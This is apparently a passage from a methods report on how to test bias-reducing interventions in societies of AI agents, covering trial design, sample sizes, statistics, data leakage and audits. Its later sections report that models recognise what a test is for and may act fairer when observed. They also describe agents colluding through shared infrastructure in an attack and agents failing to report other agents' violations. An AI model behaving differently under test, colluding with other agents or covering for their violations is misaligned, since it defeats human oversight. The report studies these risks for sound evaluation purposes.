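The example in the second row is meant to train the agent to resist a biased norm. The examples in the last two rows are meant to train it to use records regardless of which group they favor. The full set of examples would need to cover many different labels and tasks, or the agent might learn only how to treat Blue and Gold. No one has tested such a set.

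Training can have other side effects. The most effective filter tested by Hu and colleagues removed every positive sentence about "we" that it detected, including harmless expressions of pride. The researchers warn that filtering could remove authentic viewpoints. ION also made the conservative and liberal personas more alike in how strongly they favored "us" over "them". That may be welcome in a customer service agent but would be a defect in a model meant to simulate how real partisans talk.

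## How should an intervention on AI agents be tested?

The best test of an intervention is a randomized trial in which some societies of agents receive it, others do not, and everything else stays the same. Such trials are easy to run with AI agents because a researcher can run a society many times, copy it halfway through, and ask an agent the same question twice with no memory of the first time. But thousands of decisions can come from only a handful of societies, so a large data set may contain little evidence.

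### A trial, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a fair start prevents bias. In the treated societies, the orchestrator makes every agent split points evenly for five rounds, and the agents then choose freely for ten more. The trial could go like this:

1. **Fix the outcome in advance.** Before the first run, the developer preregisters the planned analysis and one main measure, such as favoritism toward strangers after round 15.
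2. **Randomize whole societies.** Treating half the agents in each society would not work, because the others would see their behavior and might copy it.
3. **Change one thing at a time.** The comparison societies also need five imposed rounds, for example with choices replayed from an unrestricted society. Otherwise the two arms would differ in how much freedom the agents had as well as in how fairly they acted.
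4. **Make giving costly.** In the test decisions, agents can keep points for themselves, since a costless task exaggerates the effect of a label.
5. **Shuffle the labels.** Each society draws its group names at random, and the software randomizes which candidate appears first.
6. **Vary the wording.** Both arms use the same several versions of the prompt, in equal numbers.
7. **Test several models.** They should come from different families, and some societies should mix them if the real system will.
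8. **Measure again later, and toward strangers.** The developer tests agents after round 5, when the rule ends, and again after round 15. Strangers show whether the change extends beyond the individuals an agent knows.

Each test decision should be a separate call that is not recorded in the agent's log, so that measuring after round 5 cannot affect round 6. Chen also had a program replay every society from its raw log to confirm that each planned prompt went out exactly once.

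The developer should report the total that agents give away alongside the main measure, because a trial that measured only favoritism could count mistreatment as a successful intervention. When members of an agent's own group mistreated it in Chen's experiments, agents on most models kept eight or nine of their ten points. GPT-5.6 Terra gave uninvolved members of its group 8.8 points less.

### One society is one observation

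Agents that share a history influence one another. If one Blue agent favors Blue in the first round and the others copy it, their choices all partly reflect the same event. Counting those choices as independent evidence is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a network simulation that records a million data packets in a single run but is still one experiment.

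The design effect measures how much information this overlap costs. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula for trials that randomize whole groups of students:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of agents in a society, and the correlation r measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than agents from different societies) to 1 (identical). With eight agents and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1. Ten such societies contain 80 agents but only as much information as 26 independent ones. An analyst who treated all 80 as independent would report margins of error 1.8 times too small, and a test meant to give a false positive 5% of the time would give one about 27% of the time.

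Making the societies larger barely helps. At the same correlation, a society of eight gives about as much information as 2.6 independent agents, and a society of 80 gives about as much as 3.2. *Intracluster correlation coefficients for neonatal trials* points out that even a weak correlation matters in a large group. With 100 agents and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is almost 6.

The simplest solution is to average each society's results into one number and analyze those numbers, as Chen did. But societies can also depend on one another. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) reports 468 runs that used only three random seeds, the numbers that determine a simulation's chance events. Each seed fixed the agents' starting opinions and the order in which they acted, so the paper warns that its margins of error are probably too narrow. Every society within an arm should have its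 own seed.

Forty societies of Terra agents provide good evidence about Terra but very little about other models. For a claim about models in general, each model counts as one observation. Chen counted models this way when summarizing results across the fifteen OpenAI models, though models from one developer are probably more alike than fifteen chosen from the whole market.

### How many societies a trial needs

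Once each society is a single number, the required number per arm is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

where s is the standard deviation between societies and d is the smallest change worth detecting. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size. To detect a one-point fall in favoritism when the standard deviation is 1.5 points, a trial needs 2 × 7.84 × 2.25 ÷ 1 ≈ 35.3, or about 36 societies per arm. Detecting a half-point fall would take more than 140.

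Many simulations use far fewer. *The Energy Society* (2026) ran each setting five times and advises caution about small differences. With five societies per arm and the same standard deviation, a trial could reliably detect only falls of about three points or more. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) uses 30 runs and criticizes earlier work that relied on a single run, which gives no way to estimate uncertainty.

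Pairing can greatly reduce the number. The developer creates two societies with the same personalities, labels and order of meetings, gives the intervention to one, and analyzes the difference between them. Whatever the two have in common cancels out. If the correlation between paired societies is c, the standard deviation of the difference is s × √(2 × (1 − c)), and the number of pairs is 7.84 times its square, divided by d². For the same one-point fall:

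| Correlation between paired societies | Standard deviation of the difference | Pairs needed | Societies in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.12 | 36 | 72 |
| 0.3 | 1.77 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 1.34 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 8 | 16 |

An exact calculation adds about two pairs to the smaller numbers. The lower rows are realistic, at least for open models whose seeds a researcher can control. Lee paired runs by seed, and the published averages and effect sizes imply that the trust gap correlates at about 0.6 to 0.9 between paired runs.

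A researcher can pair agents even more closely by copying a society after it has developed a history. Chen did this after ten real rounds, adding several alternative continuations to the same agents' logs. This method suits interventions that begin partway through, such as hiding labels in a running system. If the intervention is a fair start, the paired societies can match only in what comes before the first round.

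The formula assumes a simple comparison of two arms. For a more complicated design, researchers can simulate the trial. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) used pilot runs to generate 400 artificial data sets per setting, then counted how often the planned analysis found the built-in effect. The analysis detected an effect of −0.30 in 94% of the data sets and an effect of −0.20 in 74%. The study therefore treats a null result as evidence that the effect is smaller than 0.20, although the analysis would miss an effect of that size about one time in four.

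### When the scale hides an effect

Agents can give at most ten points, so a test may miss a reduction in a very strong bias. Suppose an agent would still give everything to its own group even if its bias were a third weaker. An intervention that weakened the bias by a quarter would then appear to do nothing. In Chen's costless task, a label alone brought many models close to the ten-point limit.

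GPT-6 Astra splits points evenly by default, so no intervention can reduce its bias unless the researcher first gives it a biased history. Developers should therefore run a small pilot before the main trial, and choose another task or model if average favoritism is close to zero or ten. In Chen's study, the GPT-4 models and GPT-5.4 mini left the most room to measure change.

### Claims of no effect

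A result that is not statistically significant does not show that an intervention failed, because the trial may have been too small to detect an effect. Lakens (2017) warns in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often conclude from such results that there was no effect. To support that conclusion, they have to show that any effect is too small to matter.

The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests. The researcher first chooses a range of negligible effects, say from −1 to +1 point. One test checks whether the data rule out an effect below −1, and the other checks the same for an effect above +1. At the 5% level, both tests succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the range.

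Two paired trials could both find that bias fell by 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5 for the differences. With 30 pairs, the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.67 to 0.27, so any effect is too small to be useful. With six pairs, it runs from −1.43 to 1.03, so the intervention might reduce bias by more than a point.

Chen uses the range of ±1 point. That is reasonable for a history effect of seven points but wide for the label effect in the stake task, which is typically about two points. An intervention that removed 40% of the label effect would count as having no effect. Researchers should choose the range before seeing the results, based on how much bias there is to remove.

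### Many models, many tests

A trial with ten models and two outcomes involves 20 tests. If the intervention did nothing and the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. Choosing one main test in advance avoids this problem for that test, but the others need a correction for multiple testing.

Chen applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method to 1,115 tests of individual models. This method limits the expected share of false positives among the results reported as significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold, which is 0.05 times the p-value's rank divided by the number of tests. With five tests, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30, the first three pass. The fourth fails, although it would have counted as significant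 on its own.

A researcher can weaken almost any correction for multiple testing by choosing how to group the tests after running them. Lee avoided this by sorting the 48 tests into three groups in advance. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* used the stricter Holm method, which limits the chance of even one false positive in a group of tests. Holm is a better choice when a single positive result would lead a company to adopt the intervention.

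### Behavior recalled from training data

Good statistics cannot rescue a test if the agents are repeating an experiment from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised this objection to a study by Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. In that study, pairs of agents repeatedly chose a letter or word, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they did not. Whole populations came to use the same letter or word, which the researchers described as a convention that had emerged without central control.

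Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory. Most models identified it as a coordination game and said that the best strategy was to repeat a successful move. Many also predicted that everyone would converge. The agents may therefore have been reproducing a known result.

Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game would help, because a model can still recognize its structure. Programming tests provide related evidence. *Soft contamination* found reworded versions of 76% of one test's problems, and all of another's, in the training text of the open model Olmo 3. Training on such rewordings raised scores by up to 22 percentage points.

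In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argued that an agent can know the game without knowing which word will win. When they asked the models, every one assumed it was playing a single opponent. If each agent had stuck with its first successful word, different pairs would have settled on different words and the population would never have agreed. A committed minority could also overturn an established convention, although agents following a memorized ending should have resisted the change.

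This is a good defense of the naming game, but it does not apply to experiments on intergroup bias, because Tajfel's task has a famous result that specifies who gets more. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that leakage may be a problem in such cases. When they asked models about the ultimatum game, another well-known experiment about dividing money, most answered that they had based their choices on published research.

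A counter-norm condition can help distinguish whether an agent's behavior comes from recall or from a response to events. In Chen's script, for example, the agent's own group favored the other group. The table shows whom the agent would favor under each of three explanations of its behavior.

| What the agent has seen | If it recalls Tajfel's result | If it tries to look fair | If it copies what it sees |
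|---|---|---|---|
| Each group favored itself | Its own group | Neither | Its own group |
| Everyone split evenly | Its own group | Neither | Neither |
| Its group favored the other group | Its own group | Neither | The other group |

In the third condition, Chen's models all followed their group, but they may have drawn on something else from their training, such as research on conformity or a general habit of continuing patterns. That matters less to a developer, because agents would bring the same habit to real work. A trial of a fair start should include this condition, because researchers can't tell from even splits alone whether the agents learned from the record or guessed that the experimenter wanted fairness.

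### The PIMMUR audit

*The PIMMUR Principles* examined 576 simulations from 350 papers and found that 91.1% broke at least one of six principles. Only 14 simulations clearly met all six. The percentages below leave out simulations whose papers gave too little detail to judge.

| Principle | What it requires | Simulations that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ from one another | 85% |
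| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to a researcher's summary | 93% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update what they learn | 84% |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not steer agents toward the result | 47% |
| Unawareness | Agents cannot tell what the experiment is about | 38% |
| Realism | Researchers compare results with data on people, not only with a theory | 36% |

Breaking a PIMMUR principle can change a simulation's result. In one simulation of fake news, the prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. When the PIMMUR team removed that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. In another simulation, agents had appeared to form the patterns of friends and enemies that a theory predicts. These patterns fell from 61% to 34% when agents had to infer relationships from conversation instead of reading them in a list. But a redesigned simulation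 of growing social networks produced much the same pattern as the original.

The 91.1% figure overstates the problem for a trial of an intervention. The audit requires realism because it concerns claims about human society. A developer who wants billing agents to treat legal agents fairly doesn't need the agents to resemble people, and should use identical agents in the trial if the real system does.

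Some of the judgments are also uncertain. When six models checked the prompts for excessive steering, GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 28% and Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted 73%, and the models agreed only moderately with human reviewers. The principle allows whatever the experiment is designed to study, so an instruction to be fair is acceptable when it is the intervention under test, but would be a violation in the prompt for the test decision.

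Keeping models unaware of a test's purpose matters most for research on intergroup bias. When the team showed the six models each simulation's instructions, the models identified its purpose 65% of the time. For bargaining games and games about dividing money, at least half of the models recognized every simulation the team could assess. The team asked directly about the purpose, so recognition does not prove that a model changed its behavior. But an agent that knows it is in a fairness experiment may be fairer there than at work. The developer should ask each model what it thinks the trial is testing, and repeat the main comparison as an ordinary task, such as dividing computing time between two colleagues' jobs.

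### Why testing agents one at a time is not enough

It would be cheaper to test each agent alone and assume that a group of fair agents is fair. Caticha and colleagues show why this can fail. They simulated populations of 100 learning agents, each with opinions on a set of issues and a level of trust in every other agent. When one agent hears another's opinion, it updates both. Group bias, with strength b, changes how much the listener seems to agree:

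Perceived agreement = real agreement + b, if the speaker is from the same group

Perceived agreement = real agreement − b, if the speaker is from the other group

In smaller simulations, the researchers compared two populations. In one, every agent had a bias of 0.5. Trust and opinions both followed the group labels, with an opinion alignment of about 0.60 on a scale where 0 means no alignment. In the other, half of the agents had a bias of 1 and the rest had none. Trust still followed the labels, but opinion alignment was only 0.03 and stayed there through very long runs.

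The average bias is 0.5 in both populations, so an audit that tested agents separately and averaged the results would not distinguish them, although one population divides over every issue and the other only over whom to trust. An intervention that worked on half of the agents could therefore change the kind of division in a society without ending it. A trial should also look for the hostile camps unrelated to the labels, because these formed even without any group bias. Otherwise, an intervention may appear to succeed when the society is still divided along other lines.

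These agents followed equations and were not language models. In separate tests, a language model changed its opinions in the direction the equations predicted 95% of the time, and its trust 86% of the time. This supports the equations for a single exchange, but nobody has yet looked for the same collective patterns in a population of language models.

*Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* (Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello, 2026) tested actual language models, giving agents a strong liberal or conservative view on one of eight topics, such as healthcare. Most of the nine models kept to the assigned view when asked about it directly. The researchers then had pairs of agents with the same view talk for 20 messages, running 50 conversations for each combination of model, topic and side. Agents often changed their position, mostly from conservative to liberal, even though no agent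 had been assigned the other side. In one model's conversations about climate change, this shift occurred in 92% of pairs, 96% of groups of five and 86% of groups of ten.

The gap between the two tests is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers averaged the answers to direct questions but took only the largest shift from each conversation, which makes opinions look less stable in conversation. After each shift, the software also rewrote the agent's instructions to match its new opinion, so a single shift could persist. A second model classified 30% of the climate conversations between liberals as drifting toward the conservative side, while the first had classified none of the same conversations that way. The study also measured political opinions, not treatment of other groups. Still, agents drifted toward liberal views so often that a questionnaire before deployment would be a poor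 substitute for observing them together.

### Harms to measure alongside

An intervention can reduce favoritism and still make a system worse, so the trial should also include situations in which that harm would show:

| Possible harm | What to include in the trial | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Lost accuracy | Shared tasks with known answers | Fewer correct answers, or more rounds and tokens per answer |
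| Lost use of real differences | Some societies where one group really is better at a task | Agents stop sending that work to the better group |
| Easier collusion | Rule-breaking that another agent could report | Fewer reports, or more joint action outside assigned tasks |

Small losses in accuracy are hard to rule out. If agents normally answer 80% of questions correctly, a trial needs about 800 independent answers per arm to have an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of five percentage points. Answers from agents in the same society are not independent, so the trial would need more than that. Before the trial, the developer should decide how large a loss in accuracy would outweigh the gain in fairness.

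To test whether an intervention stops agents from using real differences between groups, the developer must make an exception to the rule that labels carry no information. In a few societies, the developer could make Gold agents more reliable at one kind of job and check whether Blue agents still send them that job after the intervention.

Collusion deserves the most attention because a successful intervention might cause it. Agents that trust the other group more may also be more willing to help it break rules. Caticha and colleagues report that the agents in the Hugging Face attack used shared infrastructure as a message board and divided the work. Nobody has linked that attack to an attempt to reduce bias, but it shows how much agents can coordinate without instructions.

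Measuring only the gap between reporting rates can't reveal this harm. Suppose that before the intervention, agents report 60% of violations by their own group and 90% of those by the other group. The bias disappears if both rates become 90% or if both become 60%, but oversight improves in the first case and more violations go unreported in the second.
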